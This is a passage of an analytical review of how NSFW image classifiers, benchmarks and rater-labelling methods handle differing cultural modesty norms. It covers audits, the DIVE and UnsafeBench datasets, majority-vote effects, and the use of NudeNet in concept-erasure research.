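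Part of the gap may come from the pictures rather than the classifiers. The team did not match women and men for clothing or pose, and pictures from the open web could easily include more women than men in swimwear, which Hive, for example, would not call clean. The same classifier's gap on MSCOCO was 4.3 points, which suggests that the choice of pictures matters a lot. Even on MSCOCO, though, women's pictures were more than six times as likely as men's to trigger a false alarm.

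All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. LAION's classifier, for example, flagged 8.4% of the lighter-skinned group in GCC and 1.9% of the darker-skinned group. Leu and colleagues advise caution here because the first group was about eight times as large. By age, LAION's classifier did worst on people between 15 and 29, with 12.3% flagged. The other two did worst on children under 15, and Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of them. Many of these pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes, which Hive's guidelines explicitly call clean. (The paper has some slips. Its text on age swaps two of the classifiers, and it prints 0.397% for the scraped-image network on pictures without people, although 10 flags out of 11,685 make 0.09%.)

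To see what triggered the false alarms, the team mapped which pixels influenced each score. For the convolutional network they used Grad-CAM, which estimates each region's influence from the network's internal values. For the two classifiers built on CLIP they used RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. If covering a face consistently lowers the score, the face contributed to it.

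With LAION's classifier, nearly every map centred on a face, usually a woman's. In one picture, a woman stood next to a man showing much more skin, and the map still centred on her face. The convolutional network also responded to hands and to people eating. Faces mattered less with Stable Diffusion's checker. When it flagged someone eating, the map highlighted the food, whereas the convolutional network's maps highlighted the mouth. The paper prints selected maps and doesn't count how often each pattern occurred, so they are better evidence that these classifiers can react to women's faces than of how often they do.

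One explanation is that the images websites label as pornography mostly show women, so a woman's face helps predict whether a picture has that label. A classifier that relies on this clue can score well on a test set from the same websites, but that doesn't mean it enforces anyone's modesty norm. An editor at *Di Tzeitung*, a Brooklyn weekly that prints no pictures of women, would want all the GCC pictures of women flagged, but LAION's classifier let more than 80% of them through.

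### Why missed images are harder to count

The audit measured only false positives, but the complaint about stricter modesty norms concerns false negatives. The false negative rate is

(explicit images that the classifier passes) / (all explicit images in the test set),

and no one can calculate the bottom line without first collecting images and deciding which are explicit. Because Leu and colleagues had no such collection, their results can't show whether the classifiers protect women too much or too little. A classifier can flag far too many pictures of women playing tennis and still miss every picture that could get a woman into trouble at home.

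Two other studies did count misses, using nudity and pornography as the standard. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a detector of nude body parts on 300 easily recognised nude pictures from each of several sources, paired with harmless ones, and checked the results by hand. It reports missed-detection rates of 21% and 25% on two of the sources, with overall accuracy between 68% and 73%. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three open classifiers on 3,043 pictures from pornographic Reddit forums. Two missed about 5%, and the third missed 28%.

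These figures show that the classifiers make many mistakes even by their own standard. They don't measure how often the classifiers would miss a picture like the one from the Riyadh wedding party, because the test sets included no such picture as an example of something to catch. Better training could bring the 28% down to zero, and the miss rate for such pictures would still be unknown.

### Armpits, bellies and feet

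Researchers were still using open classifiers of this kind in 2025 and 2026, usually with a caveat or an adjusted threshold. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a study of the image-sharing site CivitAI, found that 85% of sampled pictures of women had a content rating above the mildest, against 74% of pictures of men. CivitAI assigns these ratings partly with open classifiers, and the study cites the 2024 audit as a reason for caution. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used Laborde's network to test whether image generators show women more exposed than men. The network was an awkward choice for this test because it had flagged harmless pictures of women in GCC about six times as often as those of men.

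*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which examines models that rate generated pictures, calls the concept of NSFW "inherently ambiguous and culturally contingent". It uses a classifier but also measures the share of visible skin, which it says implies no moral judgement. The skin measurement separates a physical fact from an opinion about it, which a single NSFW score doesn't do.

NudeNet is another popular tool. According to Riccio and colleagues, its makers first trained it on 160,000 images that Yahoo's classifier had labelled, and then on images of their own. Yahoo had trained its classifier on a private collection, so outsiders can't inspect the definition that NudeNet first learned.

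NudeNet can also mark individual body parts, and researchers often count the marks to measure how much nudity an image generator produces. *ScaleErasure* (2026) proposes a method for removing unwanted concepts from a generator's output. Before any intervention, NudeNet marked 1,042 body parts in the paper's test pictures. Armpits (485), bellies (195) and feet (31) made up 68% of this nudity count, and only three of the marks were for genitals. The new method reduced the total to 182, and two thirds of the reduction came from fewer marked armpits, bellies and feet.

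The total may still be a fair guide to nudity, because bare armpits often appear in the same picture as bare breasts. But it would also fall if a generator simply put women in sleeves. Someone in the Gulf who considers bare arms private might welcome that, though probably no one chose the measure with those norms in mind. In a test from November 2026, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises NudeNet's default threshold to 0.8 to offset its many false positives.

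### Nudes in art

If the classifiers had simply learned a liberal standard for nudity, they should flag few nudes in art. Riccio and colleagues tested this in 2024 with three classifiers: NudeNet, a version of Yahoo's classifier, and one from the dating app Bumble. An artists' campaign, Don't Delete Art, gave the researchers 143 contemporary works that social platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly older art. The table shows the percentage of each set that the classifiers flagged.

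| Classifier | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Reddit pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| Yahoo's | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Bumble's | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

Bumble's classifier flagged the least art, but it also flagged the least pornography, so it seems to be more lenient about nudity in general rather than better at recognising art. Two of the classifiers flagged female nudes on WikiArt significantly more often than male ones, although the differences were only about three percentage points. All three flagged the same 81 WikiArt pictures, of which 11 were by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, who had 53 works in the collection, and three were by Amedeo Modigliani, who had 54.

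After retraining on WikiArt nudes and pornography, all three classifiers scored above 95% on new examples of both, but each passed only about 60% of the censored contemporary works. For Bumble's classifier, this was about 20 points lower than before retraining. The classifiers had learned to recognise WikiArt, which did not help with the censored works, two thirds of which were photographs or looked like photographs.

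The team had more success with CLIP and ten phrases, five like "Porn" and five like "Fine Art Nudity". This method passed 84.7% of the censored works but missed about one in six pornographic pictures. Most of the pictures it missed showed women in refined poses and soft or careful lighting. In effect, it had learned a standard of taste that would not suit a viewer who objects to nudity itself.

Riccio and colleagues treated every artistic nude as safe, which they acknowledge is an assumption. Many people with strict modesty norms would say the classifiers are right to flag such images. The classifiers are too strict by the artists' norm and too lax by the norms of many Gulf families, because the two groups are worried about different pictures.

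Some researchers think American companies export their own culture's strictness. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, sent 161 prompts to each of five image generators from American companies or services, which blocked 24% of the 805 attempts. The prompts concerned people and topics that may carry a stigma, and the blocked ones included descriptions of a person with severe acne and an obese person. The paper suggests that American Puritanism, with its emphasis on sexual modesty, may have shaped what the companies consider safe.

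That explanation is plausible for nudity but harder to apply to acne, and the study did not test it against generators from other countries. The 24% figure is also a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose topics likely to cause trouble. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that Silicon Valley's filters express a permissive culture. A classifier can learn from American companies that ban images of female nipples as well as from those that host pornography.

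### How data filters treat the rest of the world

Developers also use CLIP to choose which web images to train on. Hong and colleagues studied this step in DataComp, a research project that gathered images and their captions from the web. DataComp first removed duplicates and material that its NSFW filters flagged, which left 12.8 billion pairs. It then used CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each remaining image and its caption, and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest values. This second filter is meant to remove captions that don't describe their images, not to remove nudity.

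On a smaller version with 12.8 million pairs, the caption filter dropped pictures from many non-Western web domains more often than pictures from Western ones. It also kept English captions far more often than those in other languages, and it removed captions that mentioned gay, lesbian or transgender people more often than captions with other identity words. Among pictures with one detectable face, men outnumbered women by 42% before the filter and 64% afterwards. The exact numbers are uncertain because software guessed the gender of each face.

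The study's findings suggest that DataComp's NSFW filters were too lenient. In a sample of about 400,000 image-caption pairs, 4,104 came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare had classed as unsafe for work, and 211 of those had sexually explicit captions that the filters had let through. The researchers did not look at the images or examine whether the filters were too strict.

The caption filter may matter more for modesty norms than the NSFW filters. A picture from a Saudi website with an Arabic caption is less likely to survive filtering than a similar picture from an American website with an English one. Any classifier built on a model trained with these data therefore starts with less material about how people in Saudi Arabia dress and which pictures they describe as private.

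### How researchers collect nude images

Current research practice makes it hard to recommend the most direct remedy for a missing definition, which would be to collect better examples. *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 computer-science papers that used real nude images. Almost two thirds of the papers had created a new dataset, and a fifth of those named no source. Others had taken pictures from Reddit, Google, 4chan or unspecified social networks, where people often post intimate images without the subject's consent. Some researchers had deliberately collected abusive material, including pictures from hidden cameras.

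None of the 153 papers discussed whether the people in the images had consented. More than half printed nude images as examples, sometimes with faces visible, and five released their datasets publicly. About a quarter described a need for hand labelling but were vague about who had done it. When a paper names neither the source of the images nor the people who labelled them, later users cannot find out whose definition of explicit content the classifier learned.

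Cintaqia and colleagues count the collection and sharing of such images as image-based abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate pictures of someone without consent. They propose a trust that would hold images from people who had agreed to this use and would help govern it. This seems feasible for nude pictures, because some adults already publish their own. Pictures that are private only by the norms of the person shown would be harder to obtain. A researcher training a classifier on photographs of women without the hijab they wear in public would have to show those photographs to labellers. Unless the women had agreed to that, the labelling would do the harm the classifier was meant to prevent.

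## Who labels the images and what majority voting discards

Suppose the women had agreed, and the researcher showed their photographs to several labellers. The labellers would probably give different answers, and the researcher would need one label per photograph before training. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, says that researchers who work with text normally treat disagreement as a problem and remove it. They take a majority vote, settle the disputed cases separately, or design the task so that raters agree more. Image datasets get their labels in similar ways. SafeVision's makers counted the votes of four models, and three of the researchers who built UnsafeBench, a set of test images, labelled the images themselves.

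### How ten answers become one label

Write rᵢⱼ = 1 if rater j judges image i harmful, and 0 if not. With n raters, the majority rule is

yᵢ = 1 if (rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + … + rᵢₙ) / n > 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Ten raters look at the picture from the women-only wedding party in Riyadh and say whether it could do serious harm. Two, who come from Gulf families that guard their privacy closely, say yes. The other eight see a woman enjoying a party and say no. The average is 0.2, so the label is "safe". If the researcher keeps only the final labels, this picture has the same label as one of a mountain lake that all ten raters passed, and nobody can later tell that two raters objected.

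During training, a computer adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty, called the loss, for scores that differ from the labels. A common choice is

loss = −y log C(I) − (1 − y) log(1 − C(I)).

Here y is 0, so only the second term counts, and it is smallest when the score C(I) is 0. A score of 0.2 would match the share of raters who objected, but its loss is 0.22, so training pushes the score towards 0, as if the two raters had been wrong. If the researcher had trained on the ten answers separately, the average loss would have been lowest at a score of 0.2.

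A test set labeled the same way can't reveal the problem, because it counts passing the picture as correct and flagging it as a false positive. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) scores a model against each rater separately, because combined labels can overlook minority views. On pictures like this one, a classifier that follows the majority would be right every time for eight of the raters and wrong every time for the other two.

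The label also depends on whom the researcher recruits. The table assumes that everyone from the community objects to the picture, that nobody else does, and that the researcher draws raters at random from a large pool. A five-five tie counts as safe.

| Community's share of the pool | Chance of a "harmful" label, five raters | Chance of a "harmful" label, ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.6% |
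| 40% | 32% | 17% |
| 60% | 68% | 63% |
| 80% | 94% | 97% |

Adding raters makes the label a better measure of what most of the pool thinks, so the view of a community that makes up 20% of the pool is less likely to win the vote with ten raters than with five. In a pool from Riyadh, the people outvoted might be those who see nothing wrong with the picture.

Counting any single objection would include the two raters' objections, but it would also let one careless rater decide a label. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) combined five ratings of how toxic an online comment was. They considered using the highest rating but chose the median because a single outlier often inflated the highest one. For five yes-or-no answers, the median is the majority vote.

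Voting can reflect different norms only if raters are free to use their own. A labeller who applied Hive's guidelines correctly would mark the wedding picture clean, even if a leaked copy would horrify her. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates crowd raters, who give their own view, from trained raters, who follow written rules.

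### The DIVE dataset

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, one of the few public image datasets with both kinds of rater. DIVE contains 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with its prompt, from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-sounding prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The team classed 300 of the pairs as sexually explicit, 250 as violent and 450 as biased. Prompts in the explicit group include "woman in maid outfit" and "lesbians at the club".

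Five policy raters, professionals trained in safety policy, had already judged every pair. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to pairs that had split opinion among these raters and the submitter, so DIVE contains more disputed pictures than an ordinary collection would. They then recruited crowd raters through Prolific, an online research platform, taking 23 to 25 people from each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. After they excluded careless raters, 637 remained. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and every pair got answers from 20 to 30 of the combinations. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found a picture and how harmful they thought others would find it, and could add comments.

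The crowd raters disagreed a great deal, with agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Groups differed modestly. A woman's score for harm to herself was higher than a man's score for harm to himself with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability for Black and White raters was 0.57. Both gaps were smaller when raters estimated harm to others.

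The policy raters labeled 24% of the pairs unsafe by majority vote. Measured against the crowd's most common score, they missed many of the biased pictures and a smaller share of the explicit ones. Two automatic filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also did better on explicit pictures than on biased ones. So the crowd disagreed with existing safety rules mainly about stereotypes, and much less about sexual content.

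Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small panels like those companies use. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores, and looked for pictures that only one of the two panels would usually flag. Panels of South Asian raters flagged several explicit pictures that the other panels passed. This is a small-scale example of the recruitment effect in the table above.

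They report greater disagreement among Latinx raters on explicit content, and Mishra and colleagues put numbers on how each group's scores relate to the guidelines. Their first measure, P, is high if the policy raters called more and more of the pictures unsafe as the group's scores rose. The second, R, is high if the group's scores separate the pictures that policy raters called unsafe from the rest. They combine the two as

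H = 2PR / (P + R).

On sexual images, Latinx raters had P = 0.34, R = 0.62 and H = 0.44, while the other four ethnic groups had H between 0.50 and 0.53. Latinx raters separated the images almost as well as the others, but a higher score from them was a weaker sign that a policy rater would object.

Latinx raters could be either stricter or more relaxed about sex, since H would fall in both cases. The result also isn't evidence of a shared Latin American norm, because across all the images Latinx raters agreed with one another about as much as with everyone else. Age made nearly as much difference as ethnicity on sexual images, with H at 0.59 for the oldest raters and 0.51 for the middle age group.

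### What DIVE can't say about conservative norms

Rastogi and colleagues recruited raters by gender, age and ethnicity. They didn't recruit by religion or include religiosity in their analysis, so DIVE can't directly show whether people with conservative modesty norms judge images differently. Religion appears in the dataset only as a subject of some images.

The recruitment rules also make DIVE a poor indirect guide. All raters lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had some education beyond secondary school. All had opted in to studies with harmful content, which people who object strongly to sexual images are presumably less likely to do. The team counted people in Prolific's "Middle Eastern" category as East Asian, so raters from Saudi and Korean families could end up in the same group.

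The two harm questions are also limited to harm to viewers, first the rater and then other people who see the picture. They leave out harm to the person shown, although AI-generated pictures often don't show a real person. A rater who thought the wedding picture was inoffensive but ruinous for the woman in it would have had no scale for recording that.

Dataset makers sometimes have a good reason not to ask annotators about their religion. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural, multilingual safety benchmark, had three Bengali-speaking volunteers label its Bangladeshi material. The team recorded no demographic data on them, partly because members of such a small group would be easy to identify. It also considered the data irrelevant to its research, but that reason is harder to accept for sexual content.

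### Studies that recorded religion, values or country

Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans how important religion was to them and had them rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The study estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. People who called religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, compared with people who called it unimportant. If people who called religion unimportant flagged 20% of comments, those who called it very important would flag about 32%. This was the largest effect of any demographic trait in the study. Being conservative rather than liberal made no significant difference.

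Mishra and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and found that the scores of groups to whom religion mattered were worse at predicting what the rest of the crowd considered severe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people with more traditional values rated vulgar posts as more offensive. A mostly secular pool would therefore probably outvote religious raters on some sexual images too. But the studies used text, and someone who dislikes swearing may not have strict views on uncovered hair or bare arms.

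*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 4,554 English comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries. At least three people from each of eight regions rated each comment. The raters also answered a questionnaire on six moral concerns. One of these, purity, covers "avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation" and is probably the closest to modesty.

The majority label often depended on the region. One comment complained about transgender athletes and feminism. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in the other four regions, including Western Europe, did not. The regions therefore don't divide into a liberal West and a conservative remainder.

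Shared moral values made some groups of raters cohesive but not others. Davani and colleagues grouped the raters by region and, separately, into six clusters with similar answers to the moral questionnaire. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.17 for the Arab region, 1.31 for North America and 1.46, the highest of all, for one of the moral clusters. But the cluster that agreed most strongly with all six moral concerns, many of whose members came from Arab countries, South Asia and Africa, scored only 1.05, which could be chance. Recruiting raters for their strong moral values would still produce plenty of disagreement. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected harm ratings of text prompts together with raters' psychological traits, also reports systematic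 disagreement.

For images, the nearest evidence on moral values comes from the comments in DIVE. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark which moral concerns 5,372 of these comments expressed. Comments about purity and comments about care for others both went with higher harm scores and lower agreement between raters. However, GPT-4o also applied the purity label to a comment that merely noted "some nudity" in a picture, so the purity result may partly reflect that people give nude pictures higher harm scores and differ over how much higher.

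Wang and colleagues also found that nudity tended to draw attention away from other concerns, perhaps because it is easier to recognise than a stereotype. They describe one picture, made from a prompt with a racial slur, that every Black rater called safe and every other rater called unsafe. People from the group at risk can be less strict than outsiders judging on their behalf.

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to addressing harm to the person shown, but it used no pictures. In the study, 1,696 people in eight countries read short descriptions of harmful Facebook posts and said how much they would fine the person who posted each one and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers used these amounts to rank 66 kinds of harm in each country, with 1 as the most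 severe. The table gives the median rank of the kinds that involve sexual content.

| Country | Median rank of sexual content |
|---|---|
| Egypt | 21.5 |
| India | 30.5 |
| United States | 32 |
| Philippines | 32 |
| Indonesia | 37.5 |
| Turkey | 37.5 |
| Brazil | 39.5 |
| Vietnam | 43.5 |

Egyptians also judged intimate images shared without consent and "creep shots", which are sexualised photographs taken without the subject's knowledge, unusually severely. Brazilians and Americans ranked intimate images shared without consent lower than people in other countries did. This fits the idea that exposure does more harm where honour norms are strong. But Indonesia and Turkey, which also have Muslim majorities, ranked sexual content lower than the United States did, so a country's main religion doesn't reliably predict how its people will judge such posts. Jiang and colleagues collected age,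 gender and education but not religion, and each kind of harm got only about 100 ratings per country. They also described the posts in general terms, so we don't know whether an Egyptian would count a picture of uncovered hair as an intimate image.

### The case for a single expert label

A company can accept all these findings and still prefer trained raters with one set of rules, mainly for consistency. On average, 4.1 of the five policy raters in DIVE gave the same answer. That is not far above the 3.4 that five people tossing coins would average, but the team had deliberately picked disputed pictures, on which raters are less likely to agree.

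Rules are also easier to enforce. A moderator can show a user which rule a picture broke, and the user can appeal, but a vote of strangers comes without reasons. Wang and colleagues say that evaluation by policy serves essential regulatory and design purposes, and that they want to supplement it with more attention to raters' own views. Davani and colleagues warn that a group's tendency to find more content offensive doesn't by itself justify a different policy for that group.

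Diverse panels also cost more. DIVE's raters received $22.50 each, which totals more than $14 per picture before fees. A company with millions of pictures to label could afford this only for a sample.

Written rules can serve a minority better than a vote. Mishra and colleagues compared the judgements of each rater group in DIVE with the policy raters' decisions and with the judgement of the rest of the crowd. Groups of Black raters agreed least with the crowd, but they were not the groups that agreed least with the policy raters. The researchers suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to marginalised groups thoroughly. If that is right, adding one sentence to the guidelines would help two Gulf raters on a panel of ten more than adding several more Gulf raters would.

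The usual objection to majority voting is that a single label discards information, because some disagreement among raters is meaningful. *STABLEVAL* (2026) examined ratings of chatbot answers and found that 8% of the answers were highly ambiguous, which rater error didn't seem to explain. It also compared three methods, and majority voting gave the least stable rankings when only some of the raters took part. This weakens the claim that voting is the best way to reduce noise, although it provides little evidence about trained experts.

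Researchers also disagree on what counts as noise. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) distinguishes random variation from systematic disagreement, but it classes differences linked to demographics as random. By that definition, the two Gulf raters' objection could count as noise no matter how many people in the Gulf shared it.

### Telling signal from noise with repeated ratings

One round of answers can't settle the matter, because two objections out of ten can arise in very different ways. The researcher could ask the same raters about the same pictures again some weeks later. For one picture, let pⱼ be the chance that rater j says "harmful" on any given day, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. The total variation in the answers then splits into two parts:

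p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of the pⱼ.

The first part is noise from individual raters changing their answers, and the second is stable difference between raters. A rater gives different answers in two rounds with probability 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so half the share of changed answers estimates the noise.

| | Two raters always object, eight never do | Every rater objects one time in five |
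|---|---|---|
| Objections per round, on average | 2 | 2 |
| Changed answers in the second round, on average | 0 | 3.2 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.16 |
| Stable difference | 0.16 | 0 |

The majority label will usually be "safe" in both cases, but it overrules a firm opinion only in the first. An estimate from ten raters and one picture would be very rough, so the researcher would need to combine many pictures. DIVE can't supply these figures because its design had many people rate each picture but did not have anyone rate the same picture twice.

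*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, a related method that estimates each rater's stable opinion and tests a classifier against that instead of the combined label. On some tasks, this drastically reduced the classifier's reported performance. The lower figure more fairly reflects how often individual people would think the classifier was right.

Raters who give the same answer twice can still be mistaken, because they may remember their first answer or misread the instructions again. The researcher would have to ask the two objectors for their reasons and recruit more people from the same community. If the new raters also object, and mention the risk to the woman's family without prompting, carelessness is unlikely to explain the objections. If they split evenly, the first two may have been expressing personal views rather than their community's.

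## What the benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A benchmark for grading classifiers is a fixed set of test images, each with a single label that researchers have derived from raters' answers. A classifier scores well when its answers match those labels, so the score measures its agreement with the raters.

### UnsafeBench

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) assembled 10,146 images in 11 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. They acknowledge that people from different cultures have different ideas of what is unsafe. To get a single definition, they adopted the content policy OpenAI had written for its image generator DALL·E. That policy defines sexual content as "nudity, sexual acts, sexual services, or content otherwise meant to arouse sexual excitement".

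The policy also influenced which images the team looked at. Qu and colleagues split its definitions into search phrases and had a language model add examples, for a total of 158. They used these phrases to search LAION's largest dataset and Lexica, an online gallery of AI-generated pictures. The examples for sexual content include "suggestive poses" and "sensual dancing". A portrait of a woman without her usual hijab would probably not come up for any of the phrases. The wedding picture might conceivably turn up under "sensual dancing", but the labellers would have had to call it safe, because it shows no nudity and nobody meant it to arouse.

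Three of the paper's authors labelled the images, with two judging each one independently and the third breaking ties. They did this themselves instead of hiring crowd workers because they thought the task needed expertise, for instance to recognise hate symbols, and because they wanted few people to see the pictures. Their agreement score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so they disagreed fairly often even though they were colleagues working from one written definition.

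The usual score on such a benchmark is F1, which combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of unsafe images the classifier flags, FP (false positives) is the number of safe images it flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number of unsafe images it misses. The table gives F1 scores on sexual content.

| Classifier | All images | Images from the web | AI-generated images |
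|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LAION's classifier (NSFW_Detector) | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |

Several of the same researchers had earlier trained the MultiHeaded classifier on 800 labelled AI-generated pictures. They credit that training for its better results on generated images. The classifier may also have done better because its builders and the people who labelled the test shared an idea of what counts as "sexual".

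These scores are less impressive than they look, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the mix of safe and unsafe images in the test. The labellers called 683 of the 1,054 images in the sexual category unsafe. A filter that flagged every image would have 683 true positives, 371 false positives and no false negatives, for an F1 of 1,366 / 1,737 = 0.786, slightly better than any of the four classifiers. The classifiers can still be useful, because most pictures on a real platform are harmless and F1 doesn't count the safe images a classifier correctly passes.

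Qu and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about images. Across all 11 categories, it scored 0.61 when they asked only whether an image was safe, 0.68 when they added the benchmark's definitions, and 0.71 when they also told it to forget its own. The model and the images stayed the same, so the gain came from telling the model whose definitions to apply.

Benchmarks with different definitions can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in art, but their benchmark, UnsafeBench, labels images by content whatever the style. NudeNet classified 92% of Riccio and colleagues' WikiArt nudes as safe, which was a good result because their test treated art as safe. Under UnsafeBench's rule, all of those nudes would count as misses.

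### NudeNet as a yardstick

NudeNet has the lowest scores in the table, yet it is a common measuring instrument in research on concept erasure, which means altering an image generator so that it stops producing something, such as nudity. (Qu and colleagues tested a version that gives one verdict per image, while erasure researchers mostly use the one that marks body parts.) *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) was an early example. It generated 4,703 images, counted nine kinds of exposed body part with NudeNet and reported how far the counts fell after the alteration. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the usual formula, the erasure proportion:

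EP = (N_before − N_after) / N_before

Here N is the number of images that the detector flags before or after the alteration.

This makes the research circular. A method succeeds if NudeNet doesn't flag the generator's pictures, even if no person would find them less explicit. If NudeNet misses some kind of nudity, the generator can keep producing it without worsening the method's score.

False positives can distort the score too. Suppose NudeNet flags 600 of a generator's pictures, but 100 show nudity and the other 500 show clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. An erasure method that only covered those shoulders and midriffs would have an erasure proportion of 500 / 600 = 83%, even though the generator would still produce as much nudity as before.

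Researchers also disagree about which of NudeNet's labels count as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) includes feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, with a threshold of 0.6. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) leaves out feet, armpits and bellies. It counts a man's bare chest in three of its tests but not in a fourth, because it copies the settings of earlier work on each test. This is sensible because the same detector then scores every method within a test, so readers can still compare methods even if the detector is poor.

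Many researchers know about the problem and have checked NudeNet against another measure. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) mentions NudeNet's biases and false positives and adds a larger model as a second judge. *VisualErase* (2026) found that male torsos, covered people, suits of armour and puppets can all trigger NudeNet. The paper counts a picture as nude only if LlavaGuard, a newer safety model, scores it above set thresholds on two questions. The researchers chose these thresholds using 83 human-labelled images.

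Chen and colleagues found that NudeNet's nudity judgments matched the majority label of three experts on 81.8% of 8,015 generated images. Only 16% of the images showed nudity, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 84% of the time. For most of their measurements, they instead used a model that answers yes or no when asked whether an image shows certain things. For nudity, they asked about "nudity, sex, seductive, genitalia". They took "seductive" and "genitalia" from the documentation of Hive, a vendor, so their test of image generators partly relies on terms meant for sorting the images of Hive's customers.

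One evaluation of 13 erasure methods used NudeNet to check whether they remove the right parts of the body. Each method's score was the proportion of breasts, genitals and buttocks it erased minus the proportion of feet, armpits and bellies it erased. The best method scored about 12 percentage points. Two methods had negative scores, meaning that they erased a larger proportion of feet, armpits and bellies than of the parts they were supposed to target.

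For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five students labelled 2,000 pictures for each of ten methods, and their labels supported the automatic results. The students only judged whether a picture showed nudity, so their labels are good evidence of how well a detector finds nudity but not of whether nudity is the right thing to look for. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* scored the same pictures with several detectors and cautions that a difference in rankings doesn't show which detector is right, since the detectors may draw the line at different levels of severity. Judging which line is correct requires first choosing a definition of explicit content.

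Some erasure methods also build a definition of "safe" into the generator. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator to treat a prompt with unwanted content like a paired prompt without it. For example, it pairs a topless woman in a garden with a woman in a garden in a summer dress. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with pictures, using an image-editing model to put clothes on nude people. The cousin at the wedding party is wearing a sleeveless dress. If every nude prompt produced a woman dressed like her, the method would be working as intended, but her family would still consider the result improper for public view.

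### Recall under a wider definition

Recall is the share of harmful images that a classifier catches:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 images that its labellers call sexual, and a classifier catches 95 of them. A community with stricter norms counts those 100 as harmful exposure, along with another 200 images in the same collection, such as pictures of women without the veil they wear in public. The classifier flags none of the 200.

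| | Benchmark's labels | Community's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images | 100 | 300 |
| Caught | 95 | 95 |
| Missed | 5 | 205 |
| Recall | 95% | 32% |

The classifier's answer for each image is the same in both columns. An engineer who sees only the first column will probably try to catch the remaining five images, which would raise the community's figure from 32% to 33%.

More generally, let r be the recall on the benchmark's labels, k the number of times more images that the community counts as harmful, and g the share of the additional images that the classifier happens to flag. Then

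recall for the community = (r + (k − 1)g) / k.

With r = 0.95, k = 3 and g = 0, recall is 32%, as shown in the table. If the classifier flagged a fifth of the additional images, perhaps because some show bare shoulders, recall would be 45%. The formula assumes that the community objects to everything the benchmark labels sexual. It also weights every image equally, although one leaked portrait may do more harm than many mildly immodest pictures.

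The numbers in the example are invented, because UnsafeBench provides neither k nor g. To estimate them, researchers would have to ask members of the community to label a sample of ordinary pictures. UnsafeBench's images would be unsuitable because the team found them by searching for things that OpenAI's policy already forbids.

### CuRSE-Bench

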